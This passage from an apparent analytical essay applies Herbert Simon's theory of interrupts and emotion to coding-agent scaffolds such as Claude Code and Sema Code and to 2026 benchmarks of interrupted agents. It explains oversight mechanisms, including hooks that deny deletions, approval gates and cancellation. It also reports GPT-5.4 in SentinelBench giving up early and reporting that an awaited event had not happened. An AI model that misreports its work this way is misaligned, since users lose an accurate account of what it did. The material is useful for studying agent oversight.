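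AsyncLLM meets Simon's noticing requirement more generally than the other designs, since a probe can watch any stream the model can read. It only partly meets the second requirement, because an event wakes a coroutine that is waiting for it but doesn't stop one that is busy. In the monitoring design, the thinker receives the new chunk and keeps generating, so whether it drops the earlier slowdown depends on its next tokens, as it did for the models that doubted their corrections. Yakushev and colleagues tested this directly by giving models a missing detail or a corrected image partway through a problem. The models could use the new information, but they were less accurate when it came late, sometimes because they had already answered.

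A developer could enforce the second requirement in code. In Python, one coroutine can cancel another, and the cancellation can take effect between two tokens, much as a processor takes an interrupt between two instructions. The cancelled thoughts would remain in their cache block, and a later coroutine could resume from them.

Yakushev and colleagues warn that when fast and slow coroutines run together, a fast one may take a harmful action before a slower one has finished the reasoning that would have prevented it.

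## Timeouts, tool callbacks, event handlers and user steering in agent scaffolds

Most agents in everyday use run a single generation loop instead of a set of coroutines. The scaffold around the loop starts tools, sets time limits and passes messages to the model, so any interrupt system these agents have must be largely in the scaffold's ordinary code. Coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer, are good examples because their makers document how they behave. They work in turns that begin with a message from the user, may include hundreds of tool calls, and end with the agent's final reply.

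Programmers use the word "interrupt" for several of the scaffold's mechanisms. To fill the interrupt role, a mechanism has to both detect an urgent condition and set aside the running goal. Most do only one of these, and some do neither.

### Waiting for a tool

In a blocking call, the generation loop pauses and the model computes nothing until the tool returns its result. This matches Simon's description of a goal hierarchy, in which a subroutine ends and returns control to the routine that called it.

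A tool's result may contain urgent news. If the log-reading agent asks for Wednesday's log and gets an error because the server has too little memory to open it, the agent learns of the emergency, but only because it happened to ask for a file, and only after the tool has finished.

Anthropic sets time limits on such calls in its coding agent, Claude Code. A command in the foreground, which the model waits for, gets two minutes by default, and the model can request up to ten. Suppose the agent starts a ten-minute command, and the memory alarm goes off just afterwards. As before, the server will run out of memory in 60 seconds, and handling the alarm takes 4. The deadline inequality fails by a wide margin:

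$$L + h = 600 + 4 = 604 > 60 = D.$$

The agent would be in time only if the alarm went off during the last 56 seconds of the command. If the alarm is equally likely at any moment, the chance is 56 in 600, or about 9%, for the ten-minute command and 56 in 120, or about 47%, for a two-minute one. A faster model would barely help, since halving the time for each forward pass would save 1.5 seconds out of 604.

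The agent can avoid the wait by running the command in the background. The scaffold immediately returns a task ID, and the model keeps working while the command runs. $L$ shrinks to the duration of the longest operation the agent still waits for, although the alarm also needs a way to enter the context.

### Timeouts

When a foreground command in Claude Code reaches its time limit, the scaffold moves it to the background, where it keeps running. The model receives a message that the command didn't finish in time and the location of the file collecting its output. If the command begins with "sleep", which only waits, the scaffold stops it instead of moving it.

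Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a similar design in Sema Code, an open framework that packages a coding agent as a library for other programs to use. When a command is slow, Sema Code detaches the shell (the program that runs the agent's commands) with the command still running in it, hands both to a background manager and gives the agent a fresh shell. They explain that killing the command would lose its partial output and may leave the shell locked, so that later commands get stuck.

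These time limits are a form of impatience, Simon's rule that a routine stops after using a certain amount of time. They end the wait while the work continues, but other limits stop the work. In unattended sessions, Claude Code stops a background command after 30 minutes by default. The model can set a limit of up to two hours when it starts the command, and can restart the command with a longer limit if the first is too short. A developer can also limit the number of turns taken by a subagent, a second agent that the main one starts for part of a job. If the subagent reaches that limit, Claude Code marks its result as partial.

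Simon adds that an impatient routine might settle for the best alternative so far, and Claude Code has a close parallel. The model can ask the user multiple-choice questions, and the user can set unanswered ones to close after one, five or ten minutes. The scaffold then submits any options the user had already selected, and the model proceeds on its own judgement.

None of these limits would take effect any sooner if the server were about to crash. If a separate supervising program shuts the agent down after two hours, one could object that this isn't impatience, because the stop comes from outside the agent's goal hierarchy, just as a timer interrupt comes from outside the running program.

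Whether the objection holds depends on what the supervisor is timing. Suppose one supervisor stops the agent after two hours, and another stops it at 12:10 a.m. because a 20-minute backup has to finish by 12:30. If the agent starts an hour late, the first supervisor stops it an hour later, but the second still stops it at 12:10. The first acts as the agent's impatience because it is timing the agent's task, while the second fills the interrupt role because it is timing another need. Simon's threshold for hunger works like the second supervisor, since the drive rises with the hours since the last meal, whatever the animal has been doing.

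A supervisor could also use its timer just to check for alarms. If it paused the agent every 30 seconds and resumed it when there were no alarms, it would work much like an operating system with a timer interrupt. That would serve as an interrupt system for any need with a deadline comfortably longer than 30 seconds.

Linux already includes roughly the right kind of supervisor for the memory alarm. A user can limit the total memory that the agent's commands may use, and if the commands can't stay below the limit, the kernel (the core of the operating system) kills one of them. The kernel detects an urgent condition and stops the work that is causing it. However, the result the model receives shows that the command failed but doesn't mention the memory limit.

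According to Anthropic's *Interactive mode*, Claude Code stops background tasks when the operating system reports a critical shortage of memory, but only if nobody has used the session for half an hour and neither the agent nor any of its subagents is working, so this mechanism never interrupts the agent's work.

### Callbacks, monitors and scheduled prompts

When a background job ends in Sema Code, the scaffold adds a structured notice to the main agent's context, which Wang and colleagues call a wake-up signal. The notice starts the agent working again if it is idle. If the agent is busy, the notice is just another item in its context, and the model may finish what it is doing first.

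This kind of callback reports that something the agent started has finished. The scaffold sends it regardless of how important the news is, and sends nothing about events the agent didn't ask about. It is still a subroutine return, although the calling routine did other things in the meantime.

Subagents make the delay longer. Claude Code normally runs them in the background, and an ordinary subagent passes only its final result to the main agent. Suppose a subagent spends 20 minutes reading logs and finds the memory alarm in minute 3. If the subagent doesn't handle the alarm itself, the main agent can't respond to it until the result arrives 17 minutes later. Sema Code polls a job's output while the job runs, but it polls less often as the job goes on, to save processor time.

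Claude Code also has a tool called Monitor that can watch for events while the agent is busy with something else. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, it runs a command in the background and feeds each line of output back to the model, so that the model can react mid-conversation. For the log-reading agent, the command might check the server's memory every second and print a line only when usage exceeds 90%.

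That command would be a noticing process in Simon's sense, and the 90% condition would act as a simple attention filter. But Monitor can't make the model drop Wednesday's log when the line arrives, so whether the second requirement is met depends on what the model writes next. If the model is waiting for a ten-minute foreground command, it can't read the line until the command ends or moves to the background.

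Another optional feature of Claude Code is a side agent that rereads the conversation from time to time, looking for something the user may have missed, such as a doubtful result. It has no tools and can't change what the main agent does. Its notes go to the user, and the main agent sees them only if the user passes them on.

The model can also schedule a prompt for later, either once or repeatedly. This is Simon's time allocation, in which each goal has its own phase of a fixed cycle. A prompt every five minutes to check the server's memory would be polling. It would be too slow for a 60-second deadline and would use up some of the model's time even when memory was fine.

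### Hooks

A hook is a program that the developer supplies and the scaffold runs when a certain kind of event occurs. Anthropic documents a large set of these events, many of which are stages in the agent's work, such as the start of a session, the moment before each tool call, or the end of a turn. By default, the agent waits for the hook to finish.

One example protects files from deletion:

1. The model asks to run a command that would delete a folder.
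2. Before running it, Claude Code checks whether any hook applies. One does, because the developer registered it for delete commands.
3. Claude Code starts the hook's script and gives it the text of the command.
4. The script finds a forced deletion in the text and answers "deny".
5. Claude Code blocks the call and shows the model the reason, and the model continues from there.

This hook is an event handler that prevents something the model was about to do. Because the model's own action triggered it, it is closer to what Intel calls an exception, which a program causes itself, than to an interrupt from a disk or a network card.

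A developer could turn the same hook into an interrupt, because its script can check more than the command. The script could check the server's memory before every tool call and, if memory was low, deny the call and give the shortage as the reason. The scaffold would then be polling for an urgent condition and setting aside at least the next step of the current goal, with $L$ equal to the longest gap between two tool calls. The script would need to exempt the command that stops the runaway process, or it would block the remedy too. If memory ran low during a ten-minute command, the script would not detect it until the next tool call, because the hook runs only before a command starts.

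If a hook's script crashes or runs out of time, the tool call normally goes ahead as though there were no hook. A developer who relies on a hook as an alarm or safeguard has to set an option that blocks the call when the hook fails.

When the model is ready to stop, the hook at the end of a turn can send it back to work, for example because some tests still fail, and the reason becomes the model's next instruction. This is nearly the opposite of an interrupt. The hook adds a condition for success to the rule for goal termination. If another language model judges that condition, it can also declare the goal impossible and let the turn end, which resembles Simon's discouragement.

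A hook can also run in the background, so the agent doesn't wait for it. Its output normally reaches the model on the next turn of the conversation. If the session is idle, the output waits until the user does something. Anthropic provides a variant that wakes an idle session at once, which would let a failed test restart an agent that had finished. This is useful, but an idle agent has no running goal to set aside.

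### Approval gates

An approval gate makes the agent wait for a person's permission before it does something risky. In Sema Code, the scaffold sends out a request and suspends the work that needs permission until the user answers or cancels. The user can allow the action once, allow it from now on in this project, or reject it, which aborts the work immediately. The user can also write a correction, which the scaffold puts into the tool's result, and the model reconsiders.

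A permission gate stops the agent, but the agent's own request triggers it, and its purpose is to interrupt the person. It can leave the agent waiting for a very long time without checking for new events. In Claude Code, permission requests never expire while the user is away, unlike multiple-choice questions. If an agent asks for permission at 6 p.m. and the user returns at 8 a.m. the next day, the agent has waited 14 hours, and an alarm that depends on the main loop may have been delayed almost as long.

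Background subagents reduce this problem. Each request appears in the main session with the subagent's name, and the user can refuse one call without stopping the subagent.

### Queued and steering messages

Users often think of something to add while the agent is still working. The product, and sometimes the key the user presses, determines when the model receives the message.

The slowest way to deliver a user's message is to hold it until the agent's turn ends. A reply in *Cursor's queued message doesn't work well with Codex models*, a thread on the code editor's forum, explains that Cursor does this with queued messages by design. In Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, the Tab key queues a message in the same way, according to *Codex CLI features*. Sema Code also queues messages, and it merges consecutive text messages into one prompt to reduce model calls. This is queuing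 as Simon described it. A message telling the agent to stop because it has the wrong folder may arrive after the agent has emptied that folder.

A faster arrangement delivers the user's message between tool calls. In Claude Code, a message sent during a tool call reaches the model in the same turn, as soon as the running calls finish. *interruption_test.go*, a test file for the coding agent Shelley, checks for the same behaviour. In one test, a program standing in for the model is set to call a tool five times, and each call takes a tenth of a second. The test sends "STOP" during the first call and passes only if the program receives the message after one result and the tool runs no more than twice.

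The stand-in stops because its programmer programmed it to stop when it sees the word. The test therefore shows that Shelley delivers the message promptly, but a real model might read it and carry on. Promptly here means after the current tool finishes. If that tool takes ten minutes, the message may have to wait ten minutes, the same $L$ as for the alarm.

A steering message is meant to affect the work already in progress. According to Vaughan's *Mid-Turn Steering in Codex CLI* (2026), pressing Enter in Codex CLI sends a message into the current turn, and the model adjusts without losing the work it has done. In GitHub's Copilot agent, anything the user types while the agent is thinking counts as steering, and there is no separate queue. Replit offers both steering and a queue, with steering as the default for follow-up messages (*Message queue*).

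Users often cannot tell how soon a steering message will take effect. In *A practical Codex app Steer workflow*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a Codex app user reports expecting Steer to insert an instruction into the model's current thinking, but the model finished its response before the message took effect. This is one person's experience with one version of the app, and it may not apply to the command-line program. Yakushev and colleagues compare mid-turn steering in coding agents with interrupting a voice assistant, but note that the exact mechanism is not public.

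Vaughan suggests steering for corrections, such as telling the agent that a settings file is in another place, and for changes of priority, such as telling it that one script now matters more than the tests. After a correction, the agent has the same goal but better information or an extra criterion. It has to set aside one goal for another only when the priority changes.

In all these products, the user notices the need and judges its urgency, the scaffold delivers the message as text, and the model reads it and may or may not set aside its work.

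Claude Code also has a key combination that takes the last step partly out of the model's hands. Pressing Ctrl+Enter sends queued messages without waiting, and what stops depends on what the agent is doing:

- If the agent is waiting for a command, a subagent or other work that can run in the background, the scaffold moves that work to the background, where it continues. The model reads the messages in the same turn.
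- If the model is only writing a reply, or is running something that can't move, the scaffold breaks off the turn and sends the messages next.

Until recently, pressing the key broke off the turn in both cases. With the newer behaviour, a ten-minute command can keep running while the model works on a new task, because the command needs the computer but not the model. Simon's serial mind would have to abandon the old task or return to it later. For the ten-minute command, the newer behaviour cuts $L$ from 600 seconds to however long the user takes to notice the alarm and press the key.

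### Cancellation

Cancelling is the user's bluntest option. In Claude Code, pressing Escape interrupts the turn, and the scaffold then immediately sends any queued messages.

Stopping an agent cleanly takes some care because the scaffold's record of the conversation must remain coherent for the model afterwards. Suppose the model in Sema Code has just issued three tool calls: run the tests, edit a settings file and restart a program. Wang and colleagues describe how the scaffold handles an interrupt at four different points.

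1. The model has written its requests, but no tool has started. The scaffold records a cancellation notice as the result of each of the three calls. Without these notices, the record would contain requests with no results, which could cause errors in later calls to the model.
2. A tool is about to start, say the edit. The scaffold skips it and records the cancellation.
3. A tool is running. The scaffold distinguishes a user who refuses the action from an ordinary stop signal, and it keeps a refusal in the conversation history permanently. The model can then see later that the user objected to this particular action.
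4. All the tools have finished, but the model hasn't started its next step. The scaffold clears out any unfinished results and ends the loop.

Like a processor's instruction boundaries, these points are places where the scaffold can leave its records in a definite state. They matter most when calls run one after another. Sema Code runs a batch of calls in parallel if they all only read data, but in sequence if any of them can change something. In the example, a stop signal during the tests would therefore prevent the edit and the restart.

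Each subagent in Sema Code has its own history, task list and tool results, and shares with the main agent only the object that carries the stop signal. One key press therefore stops all the agents, even if they are busy.

Sema Code's four rules leave a consistent record of what the agent cancelled, but none of them restarts the work, as a processor's handler does. If the user switches to a new session mid-task, the scaffold stops the old task and deletes the agent's working state before opening the new session. Wang and colleagues chose this design to prevent files or memory from one task leaking into another. This design still meets Simon's second requirement, because he allows a system to abandon interrupted work.

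Wang and colleagues tested Sema Code by building a code editor extension and a team chat service on it. They didn't measure how quickly an interrupt takes effect.

Cancellation sets a goal aside most reliably, because it doesn't depend on what the model writes next. A person at a keyboard does the noticing. If that person counts as part of the system, much as Beaudoin and Sloman counted the robot nannies as the nursemaid's senses, then a closely supervised coding agent has an interrupt system. When the same agent runs overnight, nobody is there to do the noticing, unless somebody has set up a monitor, a hook or a supervisor for it.

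In the table, "the model decides" means that the scaffold delivers some text and the rest depends on how the model responds to it.

| Mechanism | Who or what notices | Who sets the urgency | What it preempts | Does the old task resume? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Result of a blocking call | The tool, by finishing | Nobody | Nothing | It continues with the result |
| Time limit on a foreground command | A clock timing the command | The user or the model, by choosing the limit | The wait for the command | Yes, and the command keeps running |
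| Supervisor's timer for another need | A clock timing that need | Whoever sets up the supervisor | The whole agent | Only if the supervisor restarts it |
| Callback from a background job or subagent | The scaffold, when the job ends | Nobody | Nothing | It never stopped |
| Line from a monitor | A background command | Whoever wrote the command's condition | Nothing, unless the model changes course | The model decides |
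| Hook before a tool call | The developer's script | The developer | One tool call | The model decides, after reading the reason |
| Scheduled prompt | A clock | Whoever set the schedule | Nothing by itself | The model decides |
| Approval gate | A permission rule | Whoever wrote the rule | The action that needs permission | Yes, if the user approves |
| Queued message | The user | The user, but the message waits anyway | Nothing | It finishes first |
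| Steering message | The user | The user | Nothing, unless the model changes course | The model decides |
| Ctrl+Enter in Claude Code | The user | The user | The wait for a command, or the current turn | A command in the background keeps running; otherwise the model decides |
| Cancellation | The user | The user | The current turn and, in Sema Code, all subagents | Not by itself |

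## How agents behave after they are interrupted

A scaffold can stop an agent or add a message to its context, but the agent then has to respond sensibly. Simon's theory also covers how a system responds to an interrupt and then returns to its earlier goal or abandons it. In 2026, several research groups interrupted agents partway through tasks and measured what happened next.

### New instructions from the user

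In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called InterruptBench from 165 tasks on simulated websites, including a shop, a forum and a map. They had a language model rewrite each request so that it was incomplete, wrong or too restrictive, then write a follow-up message that added the missing detail, corrected the mistake or withdrew a requirement. They tried to ensure that agents needed this message to find the right answer, though agents sometimes managed without it.

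An agent first worked on the flawed request from start to finish. The software then replayed the first 60% of its actions, added the message and let the agent continue.

In one task, an agent was comparing the walking and driving times from downtown Pittsburgh to Carnegie Mellon University. It had filled in the starting point and clicked "Go" when the user wrote that the trip would start from Randyland instead. In a failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the form and reported times for the wrong route. In a successful run, it changed the starting point, had the site recalculate the route and answered. The failed run resembles those in which reasoning models repeated Wu and colleagues' corrections but went on reasoning from the original problem.

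Zou and colleagues tested six models in the same scaffold. After a message that added a detail, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 55% of the tasks within 30 actions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 44%, and Mistral-Large-3, the weakest, 23%. Most successes came within about ten actions of the message.

The additions changed the number of actions by less than one per task on average, but they made the models write more. The increase ranged from 38 tokens per task for a Qwen3 model to 1,699 for Claude Haiku 4.5. It was especially large on failed tasks. On tasks that Haiku failed both with and without the message, the message added 2,624 tokens on average.

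These success rates depend on both how hard the web tasks are and how hard it is to handle an interruption. The comparison runs never received the missing information, and no agent had the complete request from the start, so the experiment can't show how many tasks Opus failed because the information came late.

The same problem affects the test with several interruptions. Opus completed 5% of tasks with no updates, 21% with one, 36% with two and 42% with three. But each update supplied information the agent needed, so the rise shows that the information helped, and the interruptions themselves could still be harmful. For DeepSeek-V3.1, success fell from 21.2% to 20.6% with the third update. Zou and colleagues suggest that later updates can interfere with earlier ones, but the drop is only one task out of 165.

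They also conclude that weaker models cope worse with late interruptions. The evidence is unreliable, because their table gives Haiku and DeepSeek identical figures on every website at three of the four interruption points they tested, which looks like a copying error. Opus did better with late interruptions, succeeding 57% of the time when interrupted 80% of the way through, compared with 47% when interrupted 20% of the way through.

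InterruptBench tests whether an agent can change the criteria of its current goal and repair work it did under the old ones. In Simon's terms, it is as if the user required a dinner jacket after the meal had begun. None of the user's messages introduces an unrelated, more urgent goal.

### Changes to the agent's own work

Users of coding agents also edit the files the agent is working on. In *SWE-Touch*, Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) found such edits in 59% of sessions in a collection of real coding conversations. To test how agents respond, they used a program to make edits that conflicted with the agent's task. For example, an agent might be changing a function to reject negative numbers when the user rewrites a few lines so that it accepts them.

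The tasks were 200 real software problems from SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark in which an agent repairs existing code and automated tests check the result. For most of the edits, Tan and colleagues checked that the code failed the tests with the edit alone, passed with the official repair alone, and failed with both. When the agent read or changed the relevant code, the software tried to apply the edit and sent a message about it from a simulated user, up to three times per task.

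The edits lowered the share of solved tasks by 7.7 percentage points on average across nine models. GPT 5.5 lost only 1.3 points, while Qwen3-Coder lost 16.5. How well a model did without edits didn't predict its loss well. MiniMax M2.7 ranked third of the nine without edits and eighth with them.

A control experiment separated the effect of conflicting edits from the effect of interruption itself. Seven of the models also received small edits that moved the code in the right direction without solving the task. Their average fell by 0.1 points, compared with 7.2 for the conflicting edits. Interruption alone therefore had almost no effect, and the agents lost tasks because they handled conflicting changes badly.

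Tan and colleagues also tested four models without announcing the conflicting edits. All four completed fewer tasks, with losses of 1.0 to 9.5 points, but announcing the edits didn't reliably help. MiniMax M2.7 lost 9.5 points when the edits were silent and 12.0 when the user mentioned them. Failure to notice the edits therefore can't entirely explain the losses.

Among runs that failed on a task the model had solved without edits, 63.3% ended with the user's conflicting code still in place. Claude Opus 4.8 kept the conflicting code in only 17.2% of its failures, and more often replaced it with a repair that was also wrong.

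Keeping the user's code isn't obviously a mistake, however, because a user who changes a function while an agent is working on it may have changed their mind about the task. A human programmer would probably ask, but the score depends only on whether the final code passes the original tests. The experiment therefore measures how well an agent keeps to its original goal when a change in its surroundings conflicts with that goal, and the scoring counts this as correct.

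### Results from subagents

An agent that delegates work gets interrupted by its subagents. *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 200 tasks in which a main agent keeps working while its subagents do parts of the job. A controller holds each subagent's result until the task has reached a suitable state, then delivers it. The result may correct something the main agent has already relied on, or it may be out of date, incomplete or a repeat of an earlier report. The main agent has to work out for itself which kind of result it has received.

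For each task, Zeng and colleagues wrote a list of requirements for responding to one such result. The list has up to five parts: changes the agent must make ($C$), valid work it must preserve ($R$), changes it must not make ($F$), checks it must run ($V$) and the final outcome ($O$). Each part gets a score from 0 to 1. The process score $P$ is the average of whichever of the first four parts apply, and the outcome score $Q$ is the score for $O$. The score for the response is

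$$100 \times \frac{P + Q}{2}.$$

In one run, GPT-5.6 Terra was writing a research proposal about generating images when a subagent's late result added requirements for speed and memory use.

1. Terra added the new requirements to the proposal, so $C = 1$.
2. It kept the original research goals, so $R = 1$.
3. The list contained no forbidden changes, so $F$ doesn't count.
4. It never properly checked the revised proposal, so $V = 0$.
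5. The process score is $P = (1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 2/3$.
6. The final proposal met every condition for the outcome, so $Q = 1$.

The response scores $100 \times (2/3 + 1)/2 \approx 83.3$. If Terra had dropped the original goals to make room for the new requirements, $R$ would have been 0, and the proposal would probably have failed one of three equally weighted conditions for the outcome. The score would have been 50, with $P = 1/3$ and $Q = 2/3$.

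Few responses were as good as this one. The averages for nine agents ranged from 19.2 for Gemini 3 Flash to 45.1 for Claude Sonnet 5. Scores varied widely between kinds of event:

| Kind of event | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| The same report arrives twice | 8.6 |
| A subagent fails or declines its job | 12.2 |
| A partial result arrives before the full one | 21.3 |
| A correction arrives after the agent has relied on something else | 29.1 |
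| Two results conflict | 31.2 |
| An out-of-date report arrives | 40.2 |
| A result widens the scope of the task | 57.5 |
| An important result is late while resources shrink | 60.7 |

An agent that receives a repeated report should usually carry on as before. Sloman's attention filter has a similar weakness, since it can let a motive through again after the person has dealt with it. But the low score doesn't prove that repetition itself is so hard to handle, because these averages include zeros for runs in which the main agent finished before the result reached it, and each kind of event used different tasks.

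Zeng and colleagues also compared this arrangement with batched delivery, in which the main agent receives all the results together once every subagent has stopped. Agents completed 29.7% of tasks with batched delivery and 26.0% when results arrived during their work. All nine agents scored 1.0 to 6.0 points lower with interruptions, and eight of them used more tokens.

In one scheduling task, Qwen3.5 27B gave its final answer while a subagent still had part of the schedule, and the software then shut the subagent down. With batched delivery, the same model received everything and succeeded. Zeng and colleagues don't claim that the interruptions caused such failures, because the subagents ran from scratch each time and may have produced different results.

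Batched delivery is a form of queuing, which Simon thought worked well for needs that can wait. Async-RBench doesn't score how quickly an agent responds, so it measures the harms of interruption but not its main benefit, meeting a deadline. It tests whether an agent can judge if a new event matters enough to change the current plan, a judgement that Simon's second requirement depends on.

### Returning to a broken-off task

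A processor that has saved its registers can easily return to interrupted work, but an agent may have lost its whole context, for example because the session crashed or another agent has taken over.

*ContinuityBench*, a framework Aryan Gulati presented in 2026, interrupts a task at a chosen point and restarts it from the same state of the environment. Gulati tested GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash on three existing benchmarks, giving the restarted agent either no information about the earlier work, a structured summary, or the summary plus a full history of the agent's actions. The average success rate was 41.7% without interruption and 28.0% with it.

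The summary alone did better than the summary with the full history in 11 of 18 combinations of benchmark, model and interruption. Gulati concludes that more information isn't automatically better, and names "over-steering from richer context" as one way agents fail. But this is weak evidence that less information is better, because if each combination were a coin toss, the summary alone would still do better in 11 or more about a quarter of the time.

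KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, found a clearer benefit from information about earlier work. They interrupted a Qwen model on 75 coding tasks at recognisable moments, such as its first edit or its first test result, which gave 181 interrupted states. A second agent then took over each one with the files as they stood. It received either nothing more, a full log of the first agent's work, a free-form summary, or notes with fixed fields for things like changed files and test results. When the second agent was also Qwen, the results were as follows:

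| What the second agent received | Tasks solved | Median number of actions and tool results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Files only | 46.4% | 99 |
| Files and full log | 52.5% | 41 |
| Files and free-form summary | 51.4% | 53 |
| Files and structured notes | 50.8% | 55 |

The information mainly saved effort, because an agent with only the files had to work out what its predecessor had changed and rerun the same tests. Two other models also saved effort when they took over, and one of them, Devstral, solved many more tasks with the full log (49.2%, compared with 34.3%).

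The solve rates overstate how easily agents resume interrupted work, because 61 of the 181 interrupted states already contained a working solution that the second agent only had to leave intact. In the 110 states where the work was unfinished, agents given only the files solved 13.6 to 23.6% of tasks, depending on the model. With the most helpful kind of information, they solved 23.6 to 28.2%.

KC and Budathoki had the first model write the notes from its log after the interruption. An agent can therefore leave useful notes without being warned of an interruption, as long as the scaffold keeps a log.

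### Watching for events

Software delivered the interruption in all these experiments, so the agent had little to notice on its own, except when Tan and colleagues changed code without telling it. Monitoring benchmarks test whether an agent can wait for an event and respond when it happens.

*SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 such tasks on ten imitation websites. In one, the user wants to be told when a company's share price reaches $500. In another, the agent must watch a jobs page and apply for any new role that mentions a certain piece of software. In 20 of the tasks, the event never happens, and the agent succeeds only if it is still watching when the time runs out.

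They compared two tools for waiting. A sleep tool pauses the agent for a period that the model chooses, after which the agent looks at the page again. A waiting tool compares the text of the page with an earlier copy every second and uses a language model to judge whether any change is the event the agent wants. The sleeping agent is polling, while the waiting tool works like an event probe. GPT-5.4 gave these results with each:

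| | Waiting tool | Sleep tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks completed (of 100), up to 10 minutes each | 75 | 68 |
| Median cost per task | $0.23 | $1.17 |
| Median reaction time | 51.7 s | 42.3 s |
| Tasks completed (of 100), up to 40 minutes each | 69 | 56 |
| Median cost per task | $0.48 | $4.65 |
| Median reaction time | 54.8 s | 38.9 s |

The agents with the sleep tool often slept for only five or ten seconds at a time, which explains both their cost and their speed. GPT-5.4 also sometimes gave up early, reporting that it had checked and the event hadn't happened. This resembles goal termination by discouragement, in a task that calls for patience. The waiting tool didn't help on tasks where the agent had to act while monitoring, for instance by opening messages to read them. GPT-5.4 completed 50% of these tasks with the waiting tool and 60% with the sleep tool.

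Neither tool would be dependable for the memory alarm. The reaction times include the time the agent took to finish the task and report to the user. With the waiting tool they averaged 81.4 seconds, but the server runs out of memory after 60 seconds.

SentinelBench tests only part of Simon's noticing requirement, because the user tells the agent what event to look for and the agent has no other task to interrupt when the event occurs.

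In the benchmark *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), events happen while the agent is busy with a task. Its 1,120 scenarios take place on a simulated smartphone, and the clock keeps running while the model writes. In one scenario, the agent arranges a property visit with a friend and has to change the calendar if the friend replies with another time. In another, it messages some colleagues and has to order a cab if nobody answers within three minutes. *ARE* (2025), which describes the platform behind Gaia2, stresses that agents have to start such actions themselves at the right moment, not just set an alert.

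The scaffold largely determines which events the model notices. Before each model call, it adds any waiting notifications to the context. At the default setting, it includes high-priority events and leaves out low-priority ones. It therefore acts as an attention filter, but unlike the robot nursemaid's filter, its threshold is fixed and doesn't rise when the agent is doing something important.

GPT-5 had the highest overall score, 42%, but failed on the time-sensitive tasks. Froger and colleagues found that models with stronger reasoning were often slower. Long reasoning increases $h$, the time it takes to handle a need, so a model can notice an event immediately and still miss the deadline. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may do better.

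These benchmarks barely test whether agents rank interrupts by urgency. Async-RBench comes closest, with tasks in which an important result is late and the agent must choose whether to wait, cancel the work or reassign it. A direct test would interrupt the log-reading agent with two alarms, one about a server with 60 seconds left and one about a password that expires next week. It would score whether the agent dealt with the server first, left the password for later and went back to the log.

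### Whether the model, the scaffold or the test is at fault

Some of the poor results come from the rules of the tests. In Async-RBench, the run ends as soon as the main agent declares that it has finished, and if the result it was supposed to respond to hasn't arrived, the response scores zero. Stopping too early is therefore scored as a bad response to an interruption. The tasks are possible, however. For three of the agents, Zeng and colleagues ran a prepared recovery program from the moment the result arrived, and it scored between 96.4 and 98.8. The agents scored 19.2 to 39.7 from the same points. Continuations that the same models generated without seeing the result scored 3.7 to 16.1, so the agents were making some use of the result.

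The prepared program already contained the right response, so its high score shows that an agent could meet the requirements, but not that an agent could easily work them out.

A better scaffold could prevent some of these failures without a better model. Claude Code's hook at the end of a turn can send an agent back to work, and a similar check could stop an agent from finishing while its subagents still have results to deliver. Ordinary code can also easily catch repeated reports, at least when they keep their original identifier, as one did in an example from Zeng and colleagues. Out-of-date reports are harder to catch because doing so requires understanding what has changed since the subagent started.

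Froger and colleagues attribute Gaia2's low scores to the models. They tried a second scaffold that could make several tool calls at once, which saved time and tokens but didn't raise the scores. That result rules out only one improvement to the scaffold. In SentinelBench, changing one tool let the same model complete 13 more of the longer tasks at about a tenth of the cost.

Prompting helped less. When Zeng and colleagues instructed three agents to rebuild their whole remaining plan whenever a result arrived, the agents' scores rose by 2.6 to 3.5 points, and they made 7.5 to 10.2% more calls to the model. Zeng and colleagues don't report whether the agents rebuilt their plans, so it's unclear whether the agents ignored the instruction or made new plans that were not much better than the old ones.

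The strongest evidence that the model matters comes from the experiment with conflicting edits, because all nine models used the same scaffold on the same tasks. GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 lost fewer than 2 points each, while three others lost more than 10. Models that more often changed or removed the user's conflicting code tended to lose less, with a rank correlation of 0.80. But with only nine models, that correlation can't show whether challenging the edit reduced the losses or whether more capable models were better at both challenging the edit and avoiding losses.

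## Whether filling the interrupt role amounts to having an emotion

Some agents can now notice an urgent condition and drop their current task, at least if the scaffold counts as part of the agent. If emotion is nothing more than an interrupt mechanism, it seems to follow that these agents have emotions:

1. Emotion is whatever fills the interrupt role.
2. Some language-model agents contain something that fills the interrupt role.
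3. Therefore, those agents have emotions.

The reasoning is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

Premise 1 combines two claims. The first is that everything that fills the interrupt role is an emotion, and the second is that every emotion fills that role. The conclusion depends only on the first. The second matters for a different inference, that an agent without an interrupt system has no emotions.

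Simon wasn't consistent about how much he was claiming. In his conclusion, he writes of "An interruption mechanism, that is, emotion", which is close to premise 1. Earlier in the paper, he claims only a close connection between the interrupt system and much of what people usually call emotional behaviour. In a footnote, he says that "emotion", like "learning", covers varied phenomena that may involve different mechanisms.

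### Interruption without emotion

Simon's second requirement concerns urgent needs, and a timer interrupt signals only that time has passed. His theory therefore does not imply that a laptop whose clock raises a timer interrupt every 10 milliseconds has 100 emotions a second.

A laptop with a low battery is a harder case. When the charge falls to perhaps 5%, the laptop stops what it is doing, saves its work to disk and shuts down. This is very close to Simon's threshold for hunger, yet hardly anyone thinks the laptop is hungry or afraid.

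People also respond to interruptions without emotion. Someone who is reading when the doorbell rings may calmly put the book down, take in a parcel and find their page again. A doctor on night duty may get up for the hundredth call as promptly as for the first, but with much less agitation. Simon could answer that an inexperienced doctor's response is more likely to go wrong and cause further interruptions. That would explain why the experienced doctor's night is calmer, but each call still interrupts them.

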